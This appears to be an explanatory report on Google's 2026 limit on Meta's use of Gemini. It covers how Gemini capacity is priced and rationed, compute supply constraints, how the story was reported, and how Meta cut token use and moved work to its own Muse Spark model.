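# Google's 2026 limit on Meta's use of Gemini, and Samsung's quotas on advanced chips

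## How access to an AI model is sold and what limits the supply

Around March 2026, Google told Meta that it could not supply as much access to its Gemini AI models as Meta wanted to buy. Meta had sought more computing capacity than Google could provide, according to the summary in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google Limits Meta’s Use of its Gemini AI Models, FT Reports*. The Financial Times reported the limit on 28 June, and days later a Korean newspaper reported that Samsung was allocating some of its advanced chip production among customers by quota.

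Google bills for purchases like Meta's by the token, a piece of text that is often a word or part of one. It charges more for output tokens, which the model writes, than for input tokens, which it reads. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a mid-priced model, costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $9 per million output tokens, according to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*.

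Inference is the running of a trained model to answer requests. Every answer takes up time on specialised chips, so a heavy user costs the seller far more than a light one, unlike with email. Lennart Heim, who formerly led research on computing power at the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology, says in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that if ten times as many people each use AI ten times as heavily, the seller needs close to 100 times the computing power.

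Companies use Gemini through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to the model. Each request contains some text and the name of a model, and the reply contains the model's answer and a count of the tokens used. When Google has no room for a request, it returns error 429 and charges nothing. A large customer therefore has to consider its capacity as well as its bill. Capacity is the amount of inference Google can serve the customer in a given time, usually measured in tokens per minute. Even a customer that can afford a trillion tokens may not get them as fast as its software requests them.

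### What Google Cloud sells

At the time of Meta's request, Google Cloud, the division that rents out computing, sold Gemini to businesses through a service called Vertex AI. On 22 April 2026, it made Vertex AI part of a larger product, Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Google Cloud's *Consumption options* currently lists six ways to buy access. Only one, Provisioned Throughput, reserves capacity for the buyer; the other five bill by the token.

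| Option | Price | What happens when capacity runs short |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pay-as-you-go | List price per token | Google slows or refuses requests, starting with traffic above the customer's threshold |
| Priority pay-as-you-go | About 1.8 times list | Traffic above a set limit drops to Standard treatment and the Standard price |
| Flex pay-as-you-go | Half of list | Answers come more slowly, with more refusals than on Standard |
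| Batch | Half of list | Large jobs wait |
| Deferred tier | Discounted | Multi-step work by AI agents waits, for up to 24 hours |
| Provisioned Throughput | Fixed fee per unit | Google serves these requests ahead of pay-as-you-go traffic |

Customers on the Standard option share a pool of capacity, and Google Cloud assigns each organisation a threshold in tokens per minute based on its spending over the past 30 days. Organisations that spend more than $50,000 reach the top published tier, which is 10 million tokens a minute for each of the larger Pro and Argon models and 50 million for each of the smaller Flash models. Google serves traffic above the threshold when the pool has room and cuts that excess first at busy times, but even traffic below the threshold can meet delays and 429 errors. A 429 error means that the pool is busy, not that the customer has used up an allowance. Google advises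 trying again after a pause that lengthens with each failure.

Google changed these rules within the year. An earlier version, which already used the new product name, set the top threshold for Flash models at 10 million tokens a minute, and Google Cloud described it as a "predictable performance floor". The top threshold is now five times as high, but it gives customers only priority in the pool, and Google says throughput is not assured.

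Provisioned Throughput works more like a lease. The buyer picks a model and a location, pays a fixed fee for a term of one week to one year, and cannot cancel early, according to Google Cloud's *Purchase Provisioned Throughput*. Google sells it in generative AI scale units (GSUs), each of which provides a set number of tokens per second on a given model. On Gemini 3.8 Flash, one GSU provides 675 tokens per second, and each output token counts as five input tokens, according to Google Cloud's *Calculate Provisioned Throughput requirements*.

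Google gives the example of a customer who sends ten requests a second, each with 1,500 input tokens and 300 output tokens. Each output token counts as five input tokens, so a request counts as 3,000 tokens and the customer needs capacity for 30,000 tokens a second. One unit handles 675 tokens a second, so the customer needs 44.4 units and buys 45. At the one-year rate of $2,000 per unit per month, they cost $90,000 a month.

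A reservation protects a customer from a busy shared pool, but only once Google has approved the order. Approval depends on available capacity and takes from a few minutes to a few weeks. By default, requests beyond the reserved amount go to the shared pool at an extra charge. A customer can avoid that charge by having Google refuse the excess requests, according to Google Cloud's *Use Provisioned Throughput*.

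Buyers cannot save up throughput for later. *Quantitatively Right-Sizing Gemini Provisioned Throughput for Your Workloads*, a guide Broyde wrote as a Google Cloud engineer, describes a customer who has three units of throughput on a Flash model and sends a single request of a million tokens every half hour. Three units supply nearly 11 million tokens in half an hour, but Google checks use over a window of at most two minutes, in which they supply only about 725,000. Each request exceeds that amount, so it goes to the shared pool.

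### A hypothetical buyer: screening 100 million posts a day

Suppose that a social network wants a Gemini model to check 100 million posts a day for rule-breaking, at 1,000 tokens a post. The network and its numbers are hypothetical. The sum runs as follows:

- 100 million posts × 1,000 tokens = 100 billion tokens a day
- 100 billion ÷ 1,440 minutes = about 69 million tokens a minute, on average
- 69.4 million × 3, if the busiest minutes are three times the average = about 208 million tokens a minute

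To have every post checked immediately with guaranteed capacity, the network must reserve the full 208 million tokens per minute. On Gemini 3.8 Flash, that takes about 5,100 units if every token is input, which costs about $10.3 million a month at the one-year rate. If 50 of the 1,000 tokens per post are the model's output, which is weighted more heavily than input, each post counts as 1,200 tokens and the network needs about 6,200 units. The choice of model affects the number of units far more. An older list, Google Cloud's *Supported models*, gives 500 tokens per second per unit for Gemini 3 Pro and 8,070 for the much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. At those rates, the same peak would take nearly 7,000 units of Gemini 3 Pro or about 430 of Flash-Lite.

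Peak demand determines how much capacity is needed because inference can't be stored. Chip time left unused at four in the morning can't be saved for posts that arrive at eight in the evening. If too few chips are free when posts arrive, some posts wait or go unchecked. Customers' peaks also tend to coincide, because overall use of Google's models follows a daily cycle, so the seller has to own enough machines to serve nearly all its customers at their busiest hours.

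Reserving enough capacity for peak demand is expensive. On a one-year term, a unit of Gemini 3.8 Flash in constant use costs about $1.13 per million input tokens. If the network reserved for its peak, it would use only a third of that capacity on average, and the cost would rise to about $3.38. Google therefore tells customers that they generally don't need to reserve for peak demand, and that they should reserve for their steady traffic and let the rest spill over.

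That advice suits a mid-sized customer better than a very large one. If the network reserved only its average, it would send up to 139 million tokens a minute into the shared pool at the busiest times, nearly three times the top published threshold for a Flash model. This might work when demand on the pool is low, but Google cuts this traffic first when capacity is short. For customers above the published tiers, Google offers a "custom tier" arranged through its sales staff.

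### From the foundry to the token

The amount of computing Google can promise such a buyer depends on how many machines it has running. The long supply chain for those machines starts at a foundry, a business that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. Google designs its own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), while many other AI companies buy graphics processing units (GPUs), mainly from Nvidia. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Samsung, whose quotas concern this stage, is a smaller rival.

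A processor on its own cannot run a large model. It needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it working. Packaging joins the processor and the memory into one part. Manufacturers build these parts into servers, with networking and cooling equipment, and the servers go into a data centre, which needs electricity from the grid or its own generators.

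The last stage is the model service, the software that loads Gemini onto the machines, spreads requests across them and counts the tokens. At this stage, the company also has to divide its machines between customers and research. Heim mentions reports that research and development took about 60% of AI companies' computing power.

Producing a token requires every one of these stages, so the scarcest stage limits output. For example, a company with processors for 100,000 servers, memory for 80,000 and power for 60,000 could run only 60,000 servers, and adding processors would not increase its output. If a new power line raised the power limit to 90,000 servers, memory would become the constraint, at 80,000. Customers experience a shortage at any stage as fewer tokens per minute, so they cannot tell from a refusal which stage is short.

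Only the model service's capacity can be increased quickly. Better software or a smaller model produces more tokens from the same chips. Reusing text that the model has already processed also helps. On Gemini 3.8 Flash, a stored input token uses a tenth as much reserved throughput as a new one.

The earlier stages are slow because they depend on construction, and the companies involved have good reason to fear building too much. A chip factory takes years to build and bring to full output, and a data centre with its power supply often takes more than a year. Heim says that TSMC would go bankrupt if it built a factory that was less than 80% utilised. That must be an exaggeration, but the risk of idle capacity explains why a foundry does not build to its customers' most ambitious forecasts. In January 2026 TSMC announced spending of up to $56 billion for the year to expand capacity, and customers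 still asked for more. According to Heim, memory makers want to expand but lack clean-room space, and the few companies that can build memory factories are fully booked. Gas turbine makers had flat sales for a decade and now have orders for several times their usual output.

Google knew well before March that it needed more capacity. Amin Vahdat, who leads its AI infrastructure, told staff in November 2025 that Google had to double its serving capacity every six months and reach a thousandfold increase in four to five years, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *As Google eyes exponential surge in serving capacity* (2025). (Doubling at that rate gives a factor of 1,024 in five years, but only 256 in four.) Shay Boloor, a market strategist at Futurum Equities, thought Google could probably keep up this pace and named power, cooling, networking and construction time as the obstacles. In April 2026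 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the company was "compute-constrained", according to Fortune (2026). Boloor may still have been right, because capacity can double every six months and still fall short if demand grows faster.

### Four ways to ration

A seller that cannot meet demand can raise prices, make customers wait, cap how much each one uses, or favour some over others. Google's published terms contain elements of all four.

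Higher prices direct capacity to the customers willing to pay most. Priority customers pay $2.70 per million input tokens on Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared with $1.50 for Standard customers. According to Google Cloud's *Priority PayGo*, usage above 10 million tokens a minute on a Pro model, or 50 million on a Flash model, gets priority only while there is spare capacity. Heim expects prices to resolve the shortage eventually, but thinks AI companies currently prefer to limit use so that everybody can try the product.

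Queueing works for customers who can wait, and Google offers them a half-price option, Flex, which lets a request run for up to 30 minutes. Google Cloud's *Flex PayGo* recommends it for tasks such as translating documents and labelling data. In the post-screening example, a network willing to check posts some hours late could spread its work evenly over the day and need 69 million tokens a minute instead of 208 million. But queueing only solves shortages at peak times. If average demand exceeds capacity, the queue grows every day and the seller has to turn some work away.

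Caps spread a shortage across many customers but affect the heaviest users most. In late March 2026, some subscribers to Claude, the models made by Google's rival Anthropic, reached their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers that they would use up their limits faster at peak hours. Waiting until the evening is harder for a company that has built a product or an internal process on the model than for a hobbyist, so a cap such as the limit on Meta can delay a customer's projects.

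Google decides which customers to favour partly by published rules. It serves customers with reservations before those without, and gives bigger spenders higher thresholds in the shared pool, so a buyer can work out its priority in advance. But a buyer with a peak of 208 million tokens a minute has to negotiate a custom tier or wait for Google to approve a very large reservation. Google does not publish how it chooses between such buyers, or between them and its own products, when it cannot serve them all.

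## What Google told Meta, and how it is known

Almost everything publicly known about the limit on Meta comes from a single Financial Times article, published on Sunday 28 June 2026. It cited unnamed people and described events about three months old. Reuters summarised the article the same day, and Bloomberg's *Google caps Meta’s use of Gemini AI, Financial Times reports* followed. Other outlets retold it within days, some in stronger terms than Reuters or Bloomberg had used.

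### From March to June

Reuters dates Google's reply to around March but gives no date for Meta's request. The Indian Express' *Google caps Meta’s use of Gemini AI models* dates the request to March too, perhaps because it confuses the request with the reply. IANS's *Google restricts Meta's access to Gemini AI capacity amid computing constraints* (2026) says the restrictions took effect around March. That may be right, but Google could have told Meta in one month that it wouldn't meet the request and begun enforcing a cap in another.

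The notice cannot date from July, because the newspaper had already reported it in June. A later summary by MarketScale also gives March.

Signs of a shortage at Google had appeared before the June article. Pichai acknowledged the shortage in April, and on 18 May Bloomberg's *Google’s Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026) reported that Google's own AI researchers had to wait in line for machines. The June article named Meta as an affected customer and described some consequences.

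### What the newspaper reported

The central claim is that Google could fill only part of Meta's order for Gemini capacity. According to Reuters, the shortfall disrupted and delayed some of Meta's internal AI projects. Techzine, a technology news site, wrote two days later that Meta had to postpone or adjust some projects. "Adjust" suggests that Meta redesigned some work to use less Gemini, but Techzine had no source beyond the newspaper, so the word may just be a paraphrase.

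Google also restricted several other customers, but they were affected less. The newspaper attributed the larger effect on Meta to its exceptionally high demand for Google's models. None of the summaries reports that Google restricted Meta because the two companies compete.

The restrictions were still in force when the article appeared. Nusca (2026), in *Google*, a Fortune newsletter, quotes a sentence from the article stating that they "remain in place". According to the same sentence, Meta asked its staff to use tokens more efficiently because of both the restrictions and a broader push to reduce spending on AI. Reuters mentions only the restrictions. Engadget's *Google reportedly capped Meta's use of Gemini AI for coding and chatbots* reports that Google's warning forced Meta to make the request.

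Accounts that leave out Meta's effort to cut AI spending make the shortage look more severe. Meta might well have asked its staff to save tokens even if Google had sold it everything it wanted, so the request is weak evidence of how large the shortfall was.

### An unfilled order or a cut in use

A customer that asks for more capacity and does not get it is in a different position from one that loses capacity it already had. As a hypothetical example, suppose Meta was using 100 units of Gemini capacity, by any measure of throughput, before March and wanted 200.

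| Outcome | Use before | Amount wanted | Supply afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial growth | 100 | 200 | 150 |
| Freeze | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Cut | 100 | 200 | 80 |

In every row, Google supplies less than Meta requested, and a project that needed the missing units runs late. Meta loses capacity it had been using only in the last row. In the first row, Meta's use of Gemini grows by half, but a journalist could still accurately write that Google had limited Meta.

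The wording in Reuters and Bloomberg best fits an order that Google could not completely fill. Both describe Google as unable to provide as much capacity as Meta wanted, and neither reports that Google took away capacity Meta already had. Quartz, a business news site, is the clearest, reporting that Meta learned it would not receive the "full allotment" it had tried to buy.

Figures that Google published for the same months also make a deep cut to Meta's supply less likely. Thubron reports in *Meta has been secretly relying on Google's AI* that Google's models were processing more than 16 billion tokens a minute through direct API use, up 60%, or about 6 billion, from the previous quarter. Google was therefore serving far more Gemini to its customers at about the time it turned down part of Meta's order. This doesn't prove that Meta's own supply rose, since Google could have given all the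 growth to others.

Still, the way Google sells capacity can make it hard to distinguish an unfilled order from a cut. If part of Meta's request was to renew a reservation that was about to end, a refusal would have been both. Similarly, a customer above its threshold in the shared pool can get fewer answers than it did a month earlier without any change to its contract. If something like this happened to work already under way, it could explain why "disruption" was reported as well as delay.

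Several outlets described the limit as harsher than an unfilled order. Thubron's headline on the technology site TechSpot ends with the claim that Meta "got cut off", and the line beneath it repeats the claim. But in the article itself, Thubron reports that Google could not provide all the capacity Meta wanted and that Meta told employees to be more careful with their tokens, which implies that Meta could still use Gemini.

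The Indian Express wrote that Google "denied the request and chose to impose limits". "Denied" suggests that Meta got none of the extra capacity, but Reuters reports only that Google could not meet the request in full. "Chose" is easier to defend, because a seller short of capacity has to decide which customers go without, and Google did decide to give Meta less than it asked for. But the phrase also suggests that Google had the capacity and withheld it, and there is no report that the newspaper found this.

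Engadget says Meta exceeded Google's computing capacity, which, taken literally, would mean that one customer used more than Google's machines could deliver. Greenberg writes in *Google Reportely Limits Meta’s Use of Gemini AI* that Meta's demand exceeded the capacity, which is closer to Reuters' report.

The word "rationing" in The Next Web's headline *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (2026) is fair if it means dividing a scarce supply among several customers. "Capped" is also fair, since a cap can be above or below a customer's present use.

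### How far to trust the report

The central claim is probably true, because it fits what Google had said publicly about its own shortage and the Financial Times had more than one source. The claims about how badly the limit hurt Meta are weaker, because nothing outside the article supports them.

The number of outlets that carried the story adds almost nothing to its credibility, because they all relied on the newspaper's report. Bloomberg cites the newspaper and its three unidentified sources. Quartz credits CNBC for the March date and Bloomberg for Meta's use of Gemini to moderate content, but its account of the dispute adds nothing to the newspaper's. MarketScale cites the trade publication Business Chief for what the newspaper's sources said.

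It is also unclear what each of the three people confirmed. Bloomberg cites them for the disrupted projects and the advice to save tokens inside Meta, while MarketScale cites them for Google's notice. All three may have confirmed everything, or one may have known about the notice and the others only about the delays.

The summaries don't say whether these people worked for Google, Meta or neither. The detail about Meta's projects and its instructions to staff suggests that at least one of them had inside knowledge of the company. Such a person could reliably report what Google had told Meta, but would be less likely to know whether Google really had no more capacity or preferred to use it for something else. "Could not" is therefore Google's explanation as relayed by others, and the article's sources may have had no way to check it.

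The sources' motives are hard to judge without knowing who the sources were. A Meta employee whose project was late might want to blame Google. Someone at Google might want people to think that demand for Gemini exceeds what the company can supply. Neither possibility is a reason to think the account false, but either could affect how severe the limit sounds.

Google and Meta declined to comment to the Financial Times. Neither replied immediately to Reuters, which had asked outside business hours and said it could not immediately verify the report. This means only that Reuters had no confirmation of its own that Sunday. The companies' silence is weak evidence that the report is right, because a false story that Google was failing a major customer could have worried its other cloud customers and would have been easy to deny. The evidence is weak because large companies often refuse to discuss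 their contracts whether a report is right or wrong.

The best evidence from a named person is Pichai's statement in April that Google's cloud revenue would have been higher if the company had been able to meet demand. This means some customers wanted to buy more than Google could sell them, and a customer with unusually high demand was likely to be among them. The statement does not show that Meta was one of those customers, how much it went without, or that any of its projects ran late.

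### What neither company has disclosed

No figures are public for the limit, the capacity Meta requested or the capacity it received, so outsiders cannot tell whether Google supplied 95% of the order or 30%. The price and contract terms are also unknown, including whether Meta had reserved capacity, relied on the shared pool or negotiated a separate arrangement. It is therefore unclear whether Google broke a commitment by falling short, which matters because a seller that turns down a new order is in a much better legal position than one that fails to deliver capacity it has already sold.

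"Exceptionally high demand" could describe a very wide range of usage. One per cent of the 16 billion tokens a minute would be 160 million, somewhat less than the peak of the hypothetical social network in the previous section. If every token were input, a steady flow of that size on Gemini 3.8 Flash would take about 4,000 reserved units and cost about $7.9 million a month at the one-year rate. Ten per cent of the traffic would take ten times as many units and cost about $79 million a month. A company as large as Meta would probably not pay the list price.

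The delayed projects are unnamed. Meta reportedly used Gemini in several parts of its business, from content moderation to coding, and a delay would matter far more in some than in others. Meta's users might have been affected if a tool for removing scams arrived three months late, but hardly anybody outside the company would have noticed a delay to an internal coding assistant.

Bloomberg reported in May that Google had also agreed to share its own AI chips with Meta. A customer with access to chips can run the models it chooses, whereas Google runs Gemini itself as a service. But both use Google's machines, and a chip assigned to Meta is not available for serving Gemini. It is not public whether the two companies negotiated these arrangements together or traded one against the other.

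### The limit since June

Between July and early December 2026, no one seems to have reported that the limit was confirmed, denied or lifted. The latest public information on its status is the newspaper's statement in late June that the restrictions remained in place.

The general shortage continued into the autumn. In late October Pichai told investors that demand for cloud computing was enormous and that Google was working hard to increase capacity, according to La Gazette France's *La publicité ralentit chez Google*. He also said that a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, had drawn far heavier use than Gemini 3 despite limited capacity, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. Google's cloud backlog, the value of signed contracts it has not yet delivered, rose from a little over $460 billion in the spring to $561 billion at the end of September.

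Google's cloud revenue had also grown by about half by then, from about $20 billion in the first quarter to $30.7 billion in the third. That revenue covers many services besides Gemini, but Google could have met more of Meta's request without announcing it, since companies rarely publicise a change in one customer's allocation.

Meta may also have stopped needing the extra capacity. When the article appeared, it was already moving work from Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. If it moved enough, whatever limit Google had set would no longer have restricted Meta, even if Google never lifted it.

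The two companies continued to do business. On 9 November Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that three of its models, Muse Ember, Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder, were available on Google Cloud, and Pichai publicly welcomed them, according to NDTV's *Sundar Pichai Welcomes Mark Zuckerberg's AI Models To Google Cloud*. This arrangement, in which Google offers Meta's models to its cloud customers, makes a lasting quarrel over the limit seem unlikely, but it has no direct bearing on how much Gemini capacity Google sells to Meta.

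## What Meta used Gemini for and how it adapted

Meta has spent billions of dollars on Llama, a family of AI models that anyone can download and run, but it was also paying Google for Gemini. Thubron reports that Meta used Gemini to remove harmful content, detect scams, answer customers' questions, run chatbots for advertisers and write code, and that it also used Anthropic's Claude. Meta reportedly chose Gemini because it performed better than Llama. Bloomberg gives this reason only for removing harmful content and scams, while Thubron and Techzine give it for Meta's use of Gemini in general.

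Even a small difference in accuracy can justify buying from a rival. Suppose Llama misjudges three posts in every thousand and Gemini two. For the hypothetical social network that screens 100 million posts a day, choosing Gemini would prevent 100,000 mistakes a day. Reserving enough Gemini 3.8 Flash for that network's peak costs about $10.3 million a month, or roughly $3.40 per prevented mistake, and the network would also save the cost of running Llama. That seems cheap if a typical mistake results in a user being defrauded or an advertiser being wrongly suspended.

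A shortage would disrupt some of Meta's uses more than others. People locked out of their accounts want an answer immediately, and Meta (2026) says its AI support assistant typically responds in under five seconds, though it doesn't name the model behind it. A harmful post keeps getting views while it waits to be checked. A coding agent, by contrast, can often run overnight. If Meta could choose which uses to cut, it probably protected its users and advertisers first, which is consistent with the report that the limit delayed internal projects.

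Meta's plans for moderation may help explain why it wanted so much capacity. On 19 March 2026, about when Google turned down part of its order, Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI systems for content enforcement over the next few years. These systems are built on large language models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta also plans to rely less on contractors such as Accenture, which supply human moderators. In early tests, Meta's systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. They also found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta named no model here either, so outsiders can't tell whether Gemini produced these results.

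Applying such tools widely would take a huge amount of inference. People post hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram every quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Screening 200 billion of them at 1,000 tokens each would take about 1.5 billion tokens a minute on average, nearly a tenth of all the direct API traffic that Google reported for its models in early 2026. Meta almost certainly wouldn't send every post to a large model, because small, cheap classifiers can clear most posts first, but even a fraction of that volume would make Meta an exceptionally large customer.

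### Dealings with Google since 2025

By the summer of 2025, Meta was dealing with Google for both computing and models, starting with computing. McLaughlin and Huang reported that August, in *Meta Signs $10 Billion-Plus Cloud Deal With Google*, that Meta would use Google Cloud's servers, storage, networking and other services. One of their two sources valued the deal at more than $10 billion over six years, or about $1.7 billion a year.

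Renting servers does not entitle a customer to Gemini capacity. The "other services" in the contract might include Gemini, but no one seems to have reported that they do. Meta could therefore have been one of Google Cloud's largest customers without having any guaranteed Gemini capacity. Google's later agreement to share its AI chips with Meta also concerns computing hardware.

Later in August, leaders of Meta's new AI organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, were exploring whether Gemini could answer questions put to Meta AI, the company's main chatbot, according to The Star's *Meta's AI leaders discuss using Google, OpenAI models in apps*. When Meta released its Muse Spark model in April 2026, it planned to use it in place of Llama in the chatbots on WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, according to ARY News' *Muse Spark*, so Gemini had apparently not replaced Llama there.

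In September 2025 The Information reported that Meta staff had also talked to Google Cloud about using its models to improve Meta's advertising business. One option, according to Mint's *Google limits Meta’s use of its Gemini AI models*, was to fine-tune Gemini and Gemma, which means training the finished models further, on Meta's advertising data. Gemma is a family of smaller models that Google lets anyone download, so Meta could run them on its own machines even during a shortage of Gemini capacity.

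Meta disputed the advertising story. According to Oninvest's *Meta responded to reports about the possible use of Google's AI model*, a spokesperson said that Meta had always built its own systems for targeting and recommending ads and regularly tested outside tools against them. This is compatible with the later report that Gemini ran chatbots for advertisers, because a chatbot that answers advertisers' questions has little to do with the system that decides who sees which ad. Meta could also have first compared Gemini with its own systems in 2025 and bought it afterwards.

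The Information reported that Meta might use outside models only temporarily, while its reorganised AI teams improved its own. So Meta was probably already planning to rely less on models like Gemini at least six months before Google limited its use of them.

### From "no limit" to token budgets

Before Meta asked its staff to save tokens, it rewarded them for using AI heavily. In November 2025 it told employees that showing results achieved with AI would be a core expectation for 2026 (卜, *亚马逊之后，Meta也限制AI使用量了*). In January it changed its performance reviews to offer its best performers bonuses of 200% or more (Munis, 2026, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*). Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, endorsed spending on tokens with "no limit," saying his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on them and was five to ten times as productive.

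Some staff treated this as a contest. One employee built a leaderboard, named Claudeonomics after Claude, that ranked the 250 heaviest users and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". People left AI agents running for hours to raise their scores, a practice known as tokenmaxxing. In one 30-day period Meta's employees used 60.2 trillion tokens, and a later count reached 73.7 trillion. The leaderboard's creator took it down in April, two days after The Information reported on it.

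The first count works out at about 1.4 billion tokens a minute, or 700 million a month for each of Meta's roughly 85,000 employees. But it is a poor measure of Meta's use of Gemini. Claude was Meta engineers' main coding tool, so most of these tokens probably went to Claude. The count also probably leaves out moderation and customer service, which run automatically rather than at an employee's request.

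It does show why the finance department might have worried. Munis prices the top user's tokens at $5 per million, which comes to more than $1.4 million for that person. At the same price, 60.2 trillion tokens would cost about $300 million a month, or $3.6 billion a year. Meta's actual bill would differ, because large customers get discounts and not every token costs the same.

Bosworth changed his tone in April, writing in a memo that nobody should use AI for its own sake and that token use did not measure impact. Formal controls followed in June. Meta told about 6,000 employees that AI use was growing exponentially and that internal use alone would cost it billions of dollars in 2026, according to The Decoder. Until then, individuals and teams had no way to see or control their use. Meta built a dashboard called AI Gateway to track use and spending, planned automatic alerts for unusual spikes,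 and said it would introduce token budgets in 2027.

Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans to Crack Down on Employee Token Use* (2026) dates that memo to Tuesday, 9 June. That was about three months after Google's reply and nearly three weeks before the Financial Times article, so the dates don't rule out the limit as a cause. The Financial Times attributed the advice to save tokens to both the limit and cost-cutting.

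Cost was probably the main reason, because Meta also tried to reduce its use of Claude. If the main problem had been a shortage of Gemini, Meta would have had some reason to save Gemini tokens by sending staff to Claude. Instead, in the June memo, Meta steered staff away from outside tools such as Claude and towards MetaCode, its own coding assistant. Staff could still use tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

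Meta also had reasons to economise that were unrelated to Google. It had announced cuts of about 8,000 jobs to offset its AI spending. Fortune (2026) reports that its free cash flow, the money left after operating costs and capital spending, was $784 million in the second quarter, down 91% from $8.55 billion a year earlier. Meta could also cut some of its token use without losing useful work.

The later rules fit this explanation too. By September Meta had stopped counting AI use in engineers' performance reviews, according to Infobae's *Qué es el tokenmaxxing y por qué Meta dejó de exigirlo* (2026). Yet it was also encouraging employees to try Hatch, its own AI agent, which reportedly used more tokens than ordinary chatbots and coding tools. Meta therefore seems to have cared more about what it paid other companies than about total token use, although running its own models also takes up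 chips that it could use for something else.

By October the number of Meta employees using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had fallen from about 60,000 earlier in the year to 30,000. TechRadar's *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude* reports that Meta had by then imposed token limits and spending controls. Of Meta's in-house assistants, MetaCode had more than 30,000 users and Muse Code more than 6,000, according to People Matters' *Microsoft and Meta push employees towards in-house AI tools over Anthropic's Claude*. Layoffs account for part of the fall in Claude use, about 6,000 of the 30,000 lost users if Meta's cut of roughly 10% of its workforce affected Claude users in proportion. There are no comparable figures for Gemini, so it's impossible to say whether Meta's use of it fell faster or slower.

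### The move to Muse Spark

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes it as the first product of a complete overhaul of the company's AI work. Google's limit cannot have prompted Meta to build the model, because development takes far longer than the few weeks between Google's reply and the release. But Google's refusal may have affected how quickly Meta moved work to the new model.

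The Next Web says the restrictions accelerated a transition Meta was already making. This is plausible, because a team that can't get the Gemini capacity it needs has a good reason to try the in-house model early, even if that model is slightly worse. But no one has published how much work Meta moved or when, and without a record of Meta's earlier schedule, it is hard to tell whether the restrictions sped up the move.

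Muse Spark suited some of Gemini's jobs better than others. It is a natural candidate for checking posts in bulk, provided that it is accurate enough. Meta called it "small and fast by design", so it should be cheap to run. It also handles images as well as text, which matters for moderation because many scams and banned posts are pictures.

Outside models were harder to replace for coding. Muse Spark 1.1, released in July, still trailed the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI on one coding leaderboard, according to Fortune (2026). That comparison doesn't include Gemini, but it suggests why 30,000 employees were still using Claude Code in the autumn. Mark Zuckerberg presented Muse Spark 1.1 as a strong model at very low cost, but an engineer who loses an hour to a weaker assistant may cost the company more than it saves on tokens.

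### Replacing the model in a moderation system

A company can switch its software from one model to another by changing a few lines of code, but making sure the new model removes the right posts takes much longer.

The prompts usually need rewriting first. A moderation prompt contains the rule, its exceptions, some examples and the answer format. Suppose the rule bans selling drugs but allows news reports and stories of recovery from addiction. One model may apply the exceptions correctly from a single sentence, while another may need ten examples or let through adverts written as personal stories. Engineers have often spent months adjusting the old prompt to suit the old model, and some of those adjustments make the new model perform worse.

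The thresholds also need resetting. In many systems, the model scores each post from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to break a rule, and posts that score above a threshold are removed. Two models can rank posts equally well but give them very different scores. In the hypothetical example below, each model checks the same million posts, of which 10,000 break the rule.

| Model and threshold | Harmful posts removed | Harmless posts removed | Share of removals that were correct |
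|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, 0.90 | 8,000 | 1,000 | 89% |
| New model, 0.90 | 9,000 | 6,000 | 60% |
| New model, 0.97 | 8,200 | 1,000 | 89% |

At the old threshold, the new model removes six times as many harmless posts as the old model. Once engineers raise the threshold to 0.97, it makes no more wrong removals than the old model and catches 200 more harmful posts. A team that switched models without changing the threshold would conclude that the new model was much worse, or would learn about the wrong removals from user complaints.

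To find the right threshold, the company has to test accuracy again on posts that people have already judged. The test has to be large because mistakes are rare. The old model in the example wrongly removes about 0.1% of harmless posts, so a test on 10,000 harmless posts would find about ten mistakes, and chance could easily make that five or fifteen. Telling an error rate of 0.1% from one of 0.12% takes hundreds of thousands of posts. The company has to repeat the test for each rule and each major language, since a model that recognises scams well in English may miss them in Tagalog. Meta's previous systems covered about 80 languages, and it wants the new ones to cover more.

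A cautious company then runs both models on live posts for a while and acts only on the old model's decisions. This needs no extra Gemini capacity, because Gemini is already checking those posts, but the company has to find chips for the second model.

Mistakes at this stage can affect many people. Meta estimated that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content on Facebook and Instagram in late 2025, but 0.1% of 100 billion posts is 100 million. In the same period, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrong removals.

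None of the coverage of the limit mentions harm to moderation. Meta said in March that it would deploy its new enforcement systems only once they consistently did better than its current methods, which makes such harm less likely. If Meta followed that rule, a shortage of Gemini would mostly have kept older methods in use for longer. Users would have gone without an improvement, which is much harder to notice than a sudden rise in scams.

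Meta's published statistics don't yet show whether the limit affected its moderation. The integrity reports it released in March cover the second half of 2025, before the limit. Meta also said it would start using AI to help measure how common harmful content is, and that its next reports would reflect this. A change in the 2026 figures could therefore come from the new measurement method, better or worse moderation, or both. Similarly, nudity appeared to become more common on Instagram in late 2025 because Meta had changed how it trained its reviewers.

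### Surplus chips and scarce Gemini

In July 2026, weeks after the Financial Times article, Meta announced a plan to sell surplus computing capacity. Its spare chips could not have made up for the missing Gemini capacity. Google sells Gemini's answers but keeps the model, so Meta could not run it in its own data centres. Meta could run Llama or Muse Spark there, but Gemini had outperformed Llama, and Muse Spark did not come out until April.

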